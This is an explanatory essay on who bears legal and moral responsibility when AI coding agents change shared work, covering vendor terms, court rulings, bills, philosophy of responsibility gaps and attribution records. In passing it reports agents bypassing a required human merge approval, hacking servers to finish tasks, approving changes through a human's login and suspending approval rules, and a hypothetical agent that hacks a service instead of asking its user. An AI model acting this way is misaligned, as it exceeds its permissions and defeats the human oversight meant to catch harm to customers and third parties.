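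The 18 policy documents contain almost nothing about these nine steps. Five of the steps, including review and merging, don't appear at all. Words for the other four appear 70 times, but always in another sense, such as the "assignment" of a licence to a new owner. The terms make users responsible for the output but don't specify when they should check it.

The vendors' documentation is far more specific. It describes 18 ways of checking a change, 15 of which can hold up the work until the check is done. But users can turn off, bypass or never turn on 13 of those 15. For nine of the 15, Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting because the vendor doesn't clearly state it. A team could easily believe that its tools enforce a check when they only recommend one.

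Farrag and Saber found no record in any of these pages that would show a user had done the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or only a comment, and keeps the entry for 180 days. The pull request's page shows an approval, but not what the reviewer examined.

The reliability of these results depends on the classifications, most of which Farrag made alone. A second person, who had not seen Farrag's answers, classified 13 of the mechanisms by whether they force a check and 12 by whether a person or a program performs it. The two agreed on 23 of the 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. These scores are good, but with so few items the true values could be much lower. The 95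 per cent intervals start at 0.44 and 0.28.

Both disagreements concerned GitHub's rule that Copilot's agent can't approve or merge its own pull request. The second coder couldn't find evidence for the rule because the researchers had archived an error message instead of the page. The exercise exposed this mistake, a benefit the score doesn't measure, and the researchers found the right page when they checked their collection again.

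Showing that something is missing is harder than showing that it exists. Farrag and Saber originally made eight other claims that vendors had not documented something, and later readers refuted five by finding relevant passages. The claim that nothing records the user's check survived two further readings of the vendors' pages, but the five refutations are a reason to treat it as tentative. The study covers what vendors publish, not what companies do, and contains no dispute in which the missing record changed the outcome.

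### Cursor's terms and its approval agent

Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, dated 13 August 2026, users are "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Another clause makes users solely responsible for the results of a mode that runs suggested code without confirmation, including for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. Neither clause mentions Cursor's approval agent, which assesses a pull request and can record an approval if the risk is low enough.

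Suppose a team uses this agent, and the agent approves the change from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1 before the release is ready. Customers install an unfinished program and lose work. A developer may have evaluated the suggestion by comparing it with the release plan, but misread the date. Or nobody may have evaluated it, because nobody had looked at any low-risk change since an administrator set the risk limit months earlier. In both cases, the pull request could show the same approval from the agent, followed by the same merge.

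Farrag and Saber don't argue that the product contradicts the contract. On an ordinary reading, users can delegate the evaluation to anything, including Cursor's own software, and remain responsible for it. Between the team and Cursor, the team would therefore bear the loss whether a person or software did the evaluation. The difference would matter if a customer sued the team for carelessness, because the team would then want to show that someone had taken care. A developer's written comment on the pull request would help show this, but Cursor's terms don't require one.

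### GitHub's two sets of terms

Since April 2026, GitHub's terms for individual users have required them to review, test and validate any output from its AI features before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents for enterprise customers. They searched for 21 expressions of a duty to check output and found nine in the individual terms but none in the enterprise terms for AI services, which GitHub replaced in March.

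Those enterprise terms make the customer "solely responsible" for any application or agent it creates. This doesn't clearly cover Copilot's agent, because GitHub created it.

Some providers may leave the duty out of their business terms because companies have lawyers and don't need reminding of duties that general law already imposes. But Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms each contain six of the 21 expressions, so not every provider drops the duty for businesses. Sourcegraph, which also makes coding tools, includes an explicit duty to review and validate output in business terms that are shorter than GitHub's. GitHub's agreement also refers customers to Microsoft's product terms, which Farrag and Saber did not collect and which may contain the duty.

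The finding covers only what GitHub wrote in particular documents, and enterprise customers may well have the same obligation from another source. Still, it is odd that GitHub gives a hobbyist a clearer instruction to check Copilot's work than it gives a bank that runs thousands of agents.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Contracts ordinarily bind only the parties to them, a principle lawyers call privity. Scott Shambaugh had no contract with the operator of MJ Rathbun, so the operator's agreements with AI companies gave him no obvious claim against anyone. People outside a contract have to rely on general law.

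Courts have decided few cases about what AI systems say or do. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within days. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the reduced fare.

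Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary of the argument, though The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* and others attribute it to the airline.

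Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for any page on the site. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on one of them. Rivers ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay as the chatbot's operator and did not address the liability of whoever developed it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers decided the case without learning why it had given the wrong answer.

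The same reasoning could apply to the documentation page that Claude Tag corrected in Anthropic's example. If the new text were wrong and a customer lost money by relying on it, the company that published the page would probably have to pay, no matter who or what had approved the change. But the ruling was a small-claims decision about a statement on a company's own website, and other courts don't have to follow it. Liability is harder to determine when an agent acts on somebody else's system.

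Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with the tribunal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as the instrument of the person who uses it. Nearly every US state has also adopted a law under which a program can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed.

Hacking is less straightforward, because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access without authorisation, and a company may not have known what its agent was doing. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may give no clear answer. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law over its agents' intrusions, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

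### Singapore's discussion paper

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff how private law would deal with harm from agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) summarises their discussions and makes no policy recommendations.

Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases. To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that was not too remote. One member described a real case in which an agent fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to authorise the merge but was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix.

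If a fix like that broke a customer's system, the company might not avoid liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen the agent's workaround. Liability generally depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and a company that lets an agent change its product can foresee faults in the product.

Older cases about software are an uncertain guide to agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court upheld cryptocurrency trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, while the minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as a mistake. The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but an agent may do something its programmer never considered.

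The group invented a user called Alice to find where negligence law might fail. She tells her agent to book a popular class at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. The details it needs are on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the service. The hack disrupts the service further and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent recognises that it would normally ask Alice first, but decides that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

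The group considered what each party could control. The model's developer could train it to follow instructions and could warn others about its weaknesses. The company that built the assistant could test it and let users approve its actions. Alice could watch the assistant work, but doing so constantly would be a heavy burden. All of them might have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody would be at fault and the victims would bear the loss.

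Strict liability would avoid this by making someone pay without proof of fault. In one version, a single company would compensate the victims first and recover some of the money from the others later. Some members of the group worried that careful and careless companies would pay alike, while others replied that a company that releases an unpredictable product should accept the consequences. They also discussed compromises, such as capping damages or limiting the rule to high-risk uses.

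The European Union has extended strict liability for defective products to AI. IMDA notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover AI systems that reach the market there after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still show that the system was defective.

The Singapore group went further on explanations than the Canadian tribunal had needed to. Victims often can't get the logs or code that would show who was at fault, so the group suggested studying record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions that favour victims. It was also unsure whether a court should accept an agent's written reasoning as the true cause of its actions. That caution is sensible because agents' accounts of their own work can be unreliable.

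### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would extend federal hacking law to operators and developers of AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they did not add reasonable safeguards to an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

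The bill separates the developer's failure from the operator's. This distinction could matter in a case like one from Anthropic's tests, where Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Anthropic was both developer and operator, but if a customer had been running the model, a court could have examined Anthropic's conduct and the customer's separately. A developer that had tested its model's hacking skills could hardly claim not to know about them. Someone who lent the agent a login but didn't run it would not obviously be liable.

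The operator's test is less clear. Courts normally use "recklessly" to describe a person's state of mind, and the word is hard to apply to an agent. Hawley had earlier outlined the plan in remarks covered by MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and there he applied recklessness to the user's decision to deploy the agent. That version would be easier to apply, because a court could examine what access the user gave the agent and what they knew about it.

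The bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to most changes that agents make to shared work. An approval under Manji's name, a false article on Wikipedia or an attack on a maintainer's character could all do harm without unauthorised access to a computer. The bill also has no reported duty to explain an agent's conduct, though prosecutors could demand evidence in a case.

It would need to pass Congress first, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Other proposals deal with different parts of the problem:

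- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).
- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he introduced in July, would require agents to serve their users with a duty of loyalty, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).
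- A House bill would have the US standards agency, NIST, write standards to help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", as its sponsor Josh Gottheimer put it in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The House bill would help someone in Shambaugh's position the most, because he had to find the operator before he could ask for anything. But its standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

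### Unlabelled text in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a rule that depends directly on whether a person reviewed AI-written text. Article 50(4), which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, covers text that AI has generated or altered and that a deployer publishes to inform the public "on matters of public interest". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The deployer must disclose that the text is artificial, unless both of these conditions hold:

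- the content "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control"
- a person or company "holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content"

A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to netzstrategen's *AI Content Disclosure*. A later package of amendments, known as the Omnibus, changed only a different duty in Article 50, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm gives politics, public administration, the justice system and public health as examples of matters of public interest.

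A note announcing version 0.1.1 would probably fall outside the rule. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh might too. Rathbun's operator could argue that the project was a personal experiment, and a quarrel over a pull request may not be a matter of public interest. A news site that let an agent publish election reports without any human review or editorial control would have to label them.

The exemption in Article 50(4) lets publishers take responsibility for a text instead of labelling it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, whoever has editorial control takes on legal responsibility for the published content. Readers of an unlabelled article should therefore be able to assume that someone is responsible for it. But that can be a company, and Article 50(4) doesn't require it to name the person who reviewed the text. Whether it must pay for a false statement depends on other laws, such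 as those on defamation.

A regulator can't tell from an unlabelled article whether anyone reviewed it, just as a customer can't tell from Cursor's approval whether a developer read the code. The first draft of an EU code of practice would have asked publishers to document their review. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that this would be difficult in practice, and raised concerns about press freedom. They have a point, since such records could expose a newsroom's decisions to officials. But a publisher that keeps no record will find it hard to prove it qualifies for the exemption.

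### Who pays and who explains

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who answers | Who pays | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors' terms | In force between vendor and customer | The customer, usually the account holder | Mostly the customer, as between the two | Not settled |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Small-claims decision | The operator | The operator | Not settled |
| Singapore's paper | Discussion only | Depends on what each party controlled | Not settled | Not settled, though it suggests studying record-keeping duties |
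| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | The developer and the operator, each for its own conduct | Either or both, for hacking | Not settled |
| Article 50(4) | In force | The operator, if it counts as a deployer | Not settled | The operator must disclose AI use unless exempt, but need not explain the content |

A lawsuit can still produce an explanation that no rule requires in advance. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped its case. A court might treat an operator's missing session logs the same way, which would give operators a reason to keep them. But few people will sue over a small loss. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, 15 months after buying the tickets.

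Some operators may never face a court. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, including that they could take a cut of workers' tips. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* notes that no court ever ruled on the incident. Jordi Weinstock, who works on the law of agents at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would hold the owner responsible in a case like that. For agents that nobody can trace to an owner, Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds.

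A fund could compensate someone whose data an agent had leaked. It would help Shambaugh less, since he mainly wanted the operator to explain why the agent had written about him.

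## Whether responsibility is missing or only unrecorded

A court can order a company to pay without deciding who, if anyone, was morally responsible for the harm. Philosophers were arguing about that question long before coding agents existed, and some think that sometimes nobody is responsible. A better record would help only if somebody was responsible and the history omits their name.

### A bakery loses its account

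Suppose a company runs billing and card payments for small shops. In March, a manager writes a policy that lets an approval agent pass any change that affects only how the program displays information. In November, an engineer asks a coding agent to make the dates on invoices consistent. The agent switches them from day-first to month-first, in code that the billing system also uses. The tests pass because their only invoice is due on 12 December, which is written 12/12 in either order. The approval agent classifies the change as display-only and approves it, and GitHub merges it automatically.

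A bakery has a bill due on 5 December, which the program stores as 5/12. After a change that nobody at the company had read, the program reads this as 12 May and treats the bill as six months overdue. It closes the bakery's account on a Saturday morning, and the bakery can't take card payments all day.

People who call this an accountability problem may be making any of three claims:

- Nobody is responsible for the harm.
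- Somebody is responsible, but nobody can tell who.
- The company can name somebody, but that person had no real chance to prevent the harm.

Philosophers often use "responsibility gap" for more than one problem. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the term with two narrower ones, one for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and one for cases where control is badly distributed.

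### The agent as a tool

Many programmers would say that someone at the company used a tool carelessly. *Your AI Is Not Your Co-Author*, a blog post by a developer at the drone software company DroneDeploy, argues for this view. If a financial analysis program causes a bad trade, people hold its user accountable and, to some extent, its builders. The developer thinks the same applies to AI, which doesn't understand what it produces and can't answer for it. The developer sees a commit as an engineer's signature, so the person who prompted the AI, reviewed its output and committed the result is responsible. Because nobody credits a compiler as co-author, the developer objects to commit trailers that credit an AI that way.

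A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), starts from the same premise, that "a computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. If approving a change to a billing system counts as a management decision, that rule would have kept the approval agent out of the process.

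On the tool view, the engineer is responsible for using the coding agent and the manager for using the approval agent. But the blog post describes one person who prompts, reviews and commits, whereas the engineer only prompted. The developer also insists that a human should always verify a change, so the company had made a mistake before the date error. That doesn't settle whether to blame the engineer, who followed the policy, or the manager, who wrote it.

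### When nobody could predict the act

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains why the tool view works for ordinary machines. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. A machine's manual gives its operator this kind of control by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

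This division fails for machines that learn, because no manual can list everything they will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that wait, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will inevitably make some errors even if its makers did everything right. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them. Society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

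Unlike the lift, the model behind a coding agent usually doesn't change while it works, but its users can't predict its edits from a manual either. Nobody expected the coding agent to change dates that the billing system used, or the approval agent to miss the change. By Matthias's reasoning, nobody is responsible for the closure of the bakery's account.

He limits this conclusion in his footnotes. A manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift if the manual didn't properly warn of its dangers. Similarly, the manager might be responsible for adopting the policy even if nobody is responsible for this error.

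Matthias also rejects the remedy of having a human expert check each result. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The billing company, however, employed an engineer who could have read the change before it was merged. Matthias counts supervision as impossible when nobody could do it or when it is too expensive. This is the weakest part of his argument when applied to the bakery, because a company that saves money by leaving changes unread has made a choice, and somebody there can be asked to justify it.

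He also dismisses statistics as an answer, arguing that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't let anyone predict what a particular lift will do. That is true, but the manager could judge the policy without predicting the date error, just by knowing that agents sometimes mistake a change in what a program does for a change in how it looks. Singapore's discussion group reasoned similarly about negligence.

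### Philosophers who see no gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two cases. If the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible. If it can't, and a machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then blaming anyone would make no sense, and the demand for a culprit is mistaken.

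The bakery's loss can be traced to people. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) add that humans routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control. If that removed responsibility, people would not be responsible for much of what they do in ordinary life. A restaurant owner can't predict which order a new waiter will get wrong, but customers still expect the owner to deal with the mistake.

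Tigard would repair any mismatch by holding designers, programmers or users to account afterwards, or by changing how people deal with the technology in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) questions whether measures against designers would correspond to the harm a neural network caused. It also objects that fixing a faulty network doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe ones. The first objection matters here because holding the people involved to account leaves open whether the bakery should start with the engineer, the manager or the company that trained the model.

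In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) thinks the real trouble is that too many people are responsible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an answer, and it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and walk away. For Kiener, people owe such an answer, even if they aren't at fault, if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

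On this view, the engineer, the manager, whoever wrote the tests and some of the model developer's staff could all owe the bakery an answer. Kiener sees a dilemma, because in practice nobody can question them all, and questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone to volunteer to answer, which gives others permission to hold that person to account.

But it would not be arbitrary to start with the manager, who could have changed the policy at any time. Kiener himself accepts that a greater share of responsibility may make it right to approach one person before the others. A more serious weakness is that an answer may contain very little. When the driver clearly did nothing wrong, something like "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires more, because it includes possible consequences.

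Others, including the philosopher Peter Königs, accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't think they need be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

### The person nearest the failure

People who want somebody to blame may choose whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

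One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, although the automatic system had that information, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse, but objects that coverage of their mistakes drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

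Rules can have the same effect as headlines. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft, and they have kept that wording for decades while software has taken over most of the flying.

At the billing company, the engineer is probably the crumple zone, because their name is on the request that led to the change. If the approval agent had used a colleague's login, as agents used Manji's at Bashi AI, that colleague might take the blame instead. Farrag and Saber find the same structure in vendors' documents, such as Cursor's.

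Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the fault. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. This suggests that the engineer would be treated more fairly if the company investigated before naming anyone.

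Elish's concept is a warning against blaming the engineer alone, but it doesn't determine who should be blamed instead or excuse everyone near the failure. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's cases, had just over four minutes, amid a confusing series of alarms, before they crashed. The engineer could have spent an hour reading the change, unless agents had produced hundreds of other changes that day or the company discouraged people from delaying a merge. Those facts determine whether the engineer had a real chance to prevent the harm, but the pull request doesn't record them.

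Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." By this rule, the manager would be accountable for the policy, and an employee who reviews a single case would be responsible only for the decision they could really make.

### Authority without the capacity to check

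Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole organisations. They define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that nobody had both the authority to make and the capacity to understand. For a decision *D* and any person or body *E*:

*Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))*

Authority is the formal right to make the decision, whether or not the person understands it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it might fail.

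When agents produce changes faster than people can check them, a reviewer may approve changes without understanding them. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 20 changes a day. If agents produce 300, an eight-hour day allows about a minute and a half for each, so the reviewer just checks that the automated tests passed and clicks "Approve". Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They argue that adding more tests makes this worse, because each passing test gives a busy reviewer another reason not to read the code.

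After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, which may have relied on an agent's own report that it had finished. Everyone followed the procedure, but nobody both authorised the change and understood it.

The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The claim is that beyond some volume, checking stops working as a basis for decisions instead of getting gradually worse. That seems too strong, because the engineer at Bashi AI who read much but not all of each change was still checking, though imperfectly.

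The bakery's case fits their definition only in part. Their argument about volume assumes that a person signs off on each change, but here an agent did. If the manager's policy counts as authority over the merge, the manager had authority but never saw the change. The engineer could have understood it but may have had no say once the policy let it through, in which case nobody had both authority over the change and the chance to understand it.

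But the manager who wrote the policy earlier had the authority to do so and presumably had time to consider which mistakes it might let through. The same is true of whoever decided how many changes the agents could make in a day. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined" once agents outpace reviewers, but their conclusion applies only to individual changes.

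Their proposals reflect this. An organisation can slow the agents down, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or accept liability as an organisation for what the system decides. They limit the argument to decisions that can't be undone or that would do serious harm if wrong, so a team that lets agents correct typos doesn't face the same choice.

### Making the agent responsible

Another proposal is to hold the approval agent itself responsible. Danaher reports that Tigard is open to attributing some kinds of responsibility to some machines. The philosopher Christian List goes further and suggests treating some AI systems like group agents, with a form of moral and legal responsibility. Companies, for example, are groups that people hold responsible as a unit.

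The comparison is of limited help to the bakery, because a company has money to pay compensation and staff who can explain its decisions, while the approval agent has neither of its own. The billing company could blame the agent and replace it without compensating the bakery or changing the manager's policy.

Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an essay by a bioethicist, calls this "responsibility laundering". An agent can write an apology, but it can't bear a penalty or repair the damage. When TomWikiAssist promised to take responsibility for its Wikipedia edits, the editors still had to look for its operator. An article on AIhub argues that blaming a failure on a system's autonomy draws attention away from the people who trained it, gave it permissions and decided to use it.

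The bioethicist would instead require a "human-of-record" for each agent, a publicly named person who sets its limits, can stop it and remains answerable if it exceeds them. A company could abuse this by naming a junior employee, who would then become a crumple zone. The bioethicist tries to prevent that by insisting that the person have real authority over the agent.

### How each view applies to the bakery

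| View | Who is responsible | For what | Claim it supports or rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool | The engineer and the manager, and to some extent the tools' makers | The harm from using the tools | Rejects the claim that nobody is responsible |
| Matthias | Nobody for the error, perhaps the manager for the policy | Failing to allow for known dangers | Supports the claim that nobody is responsible for the error |
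| Tigard | Any people to whom the harm can be traced | Their part in it | Rejects the claim that nobody is responsible |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against such harm | Giving an answer, even without fault | Rejects the claim that nobody is responsible |
| Elish | Not settled, but not the engineer alone | Depends on who had control | Supports the claim that the person named had little chance to prevent the harm |
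| Romanchuk and Bondar | Nobody for the single change, unless the company makes someone responsible for the whole system | The system's results | Supports the claim that nobody is responsible for the change, and that a rushed approver had little chance |

Whether somebody is responsible but can't be identified is mainly a question of fact, so most of these views have little bearing on it. Suppose the manager had read the date change and told the approval agent in a chat to pass it, and the chat no longer exists. The manager would be responsible, but the bakery couldn't prove it. The 71 approvals through Manji's account may include cases like this. A reliable record of the instruction would solve that problem.

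A more secure log would not help if the company had required an engineer to approve 300 changes in one day. The log would correctly name the engineer, and the added security would only make the name harder to dispute. The engineer would need evidence of the workload and of what happened to people who refused to approve changes. The remedy would be fewer changes or more reviewers.

The claim that nobody is responsible is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out everyone who could have prevented the harm at any stage. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) notes that in some AI cases nobody has a relevant role. But in the bakery's case, a manager's role was to decide what could merge without a person's approval, and the manager had eight months to revise that decision. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that talk of responsibility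 gaps diverts attention from failures of control like this one, and propose a "duty of moral control". Here, that duty would require the manager to make sure that whatever approved the changes could tell a change to a billing rule from a change to the layout.

Matthias may therefore be right that nobody is responsible for the particular mistake with the dates, while the manager is still responsible for the policy that let it through. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on what they knew. If the approval agent had already passed two harmful changes as display changes and the manager had seen the reports, keeping the policy was careless. If the manager had tested the policy on hundreds of old changes without finding a serious mistake, it may have been reasonable. The policy file's history might not include the tests or the reports.

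## Ways to record who asked, who acted and who decided

The billing company will need a record made at the time of a change to know, after another mistake, whether a manager had seen it. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection software can't recover a signature once a developer has removed it, so they advise the makers of agents to record attribution when an agent commits a change. Companies, researchers and standards bodies have proposed many ways to keep such records. Most are better at showing who wrote a change than who decided to accept it.

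### Separate accounts for agents

An organisation can give each agent its own account instead of letting it use a person's login. Copilot, Devin and Jules already commit from their own accounts. At Bashi AI, the session that planned work and the session that reviewed changes could each have had an account. GitHub would then have shown which agent opened a pull request and which one commented on it. With separate accounts, the account that recorded a change is good evidence of who wrote it, but it doesn't show who asked for it.

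Agent accounts help only from the day a team sets them up. Lu and colleagues gave their agents identities partway through the project, so most of the project's commits remain under human accounts. An agent can also keep using a person's login if the access key is still on the computer where the agent runs.

### Approvals that only people can give

An agent with its own account could still approve changes. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so an agent's approval could satisfy a rule that requires one approval. *Who Approved This?* therefore proposes using a code-owners file, which lists the accounts responsible for each part of a program. If the file lists only people and the project requires a code owner's approval, an agent's review doesn't count as that approval. Agents could still open and merge pull requests, but only people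 could change the protection settings, which matters because sessions at Bashi AI had used Manji's rights to suspend the approval rule.

The list offers no protection if an agent can log in as someone on it. If Manji had been on the list, GitHub could have counted the 71 approvals that agents submitted through Manji's account. Manji therefore also wants only people to have the credentials for approving changes.

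Having the agent record who decided in each session is simpler, but the note is weak evidence because the agent can write it without the person's consent. For example, the agent might misread a message or treat an old instruction to keep work moving as approval. Adding a session number doesn't make the note more reliable unless the platform ties that number to the agent's own account, because the agent could type any number.

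An approval from an account that no agent can use is better evidence, because a session can't produce one by mistake. A reviewer might give it from a phone that no agent controls. This approval is the most direct record of who decided, though the reviewer can still approve a change without reading any of it. Manji suggests that teams agree on what an approval means, since one engineer at Bashi AI approved changes without reading every line. Manji also advises reviewers to put any conditions in a request for changes, since GitHub counts a conditional approval as a full approval.

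A log may keep the outcome of an approval without the evidence the reviewer saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying the approval to a frozen copy of that evidence, the version of the policy in force and the steps the workflow had taken. Only a component that checks all this first would hold the merge credential, because an agent that held it could skip the check. The record would help in a dispute by showing what was on the reviewer's screen, but it would not show how much the reviewer took in.

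### From a commit to the session's log

Since March 2026, commits by Copilot's background agent have included an Agent-Logs-Url trailer that links to the session's log. The log contains the agent's written reasoning and the tools it used, and people with access to the session can also read the prompts. Together, the log and prompts are good evidence of who asked for a change and what they asked for. The log also shows how the agent made the edit, though the written reasoning may not be the real cause of it. The log doesn't record who later accepted the result, because acceptance happens on the pull request.

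A link is useful only while the log exists. GitHub calls its link permanent. According to its *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive Copilot's cloud sessions but not delete them. They can delete sessions that ran on their own computers. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so a link to one would soon stop working unless the team had saved a copy.

Keeping a summary instead of the full log is risky. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes how developers linked readable session logs to the issue behind each change. They found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided, and they suggest telling the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. That may help, but the agent would still choose what counts as important.

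Large companies can also search GitHub's audit log for agents' actions over the past 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes separate fields for whether the actor is an agent, which session it acted in and who started that session. Farrag and Saber found the session field listed for only one kind of event, the opening of a pull request. Since July, some enterprise customers have been able to collect and keep their own copies of prompts, responses and tool calls through a preview described in GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026).

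### Labels on individual lines

A commit has one author field, but an agent may have written one line of it and a person the next. Git AI, a free extension to Git, records who wrote each line in three steps:

1. After an agent edits a file, a small program marks the new lines as the agent's. If the developer edits the file between the agent's runs, those lines are marked as human.
2. When someone commits, Git AI combines these marks into a list of line ranges and sessions, with the agent, the model and the human author for each session. It attaches the list as a Git note, which stays outside the commit message.
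3. When someone rewrites the history, Git AI copies the labels to the new commits.

The third step is necessary because Git gives a commit a new identifier when somebody changes it. For example, teams often squash several commits into one, and ordinary notes would stay attached to the old commits. Git AI handles squashing and most other common operations, but its listed gaps include one way of renaming files and one tool for rewriting a whole history.

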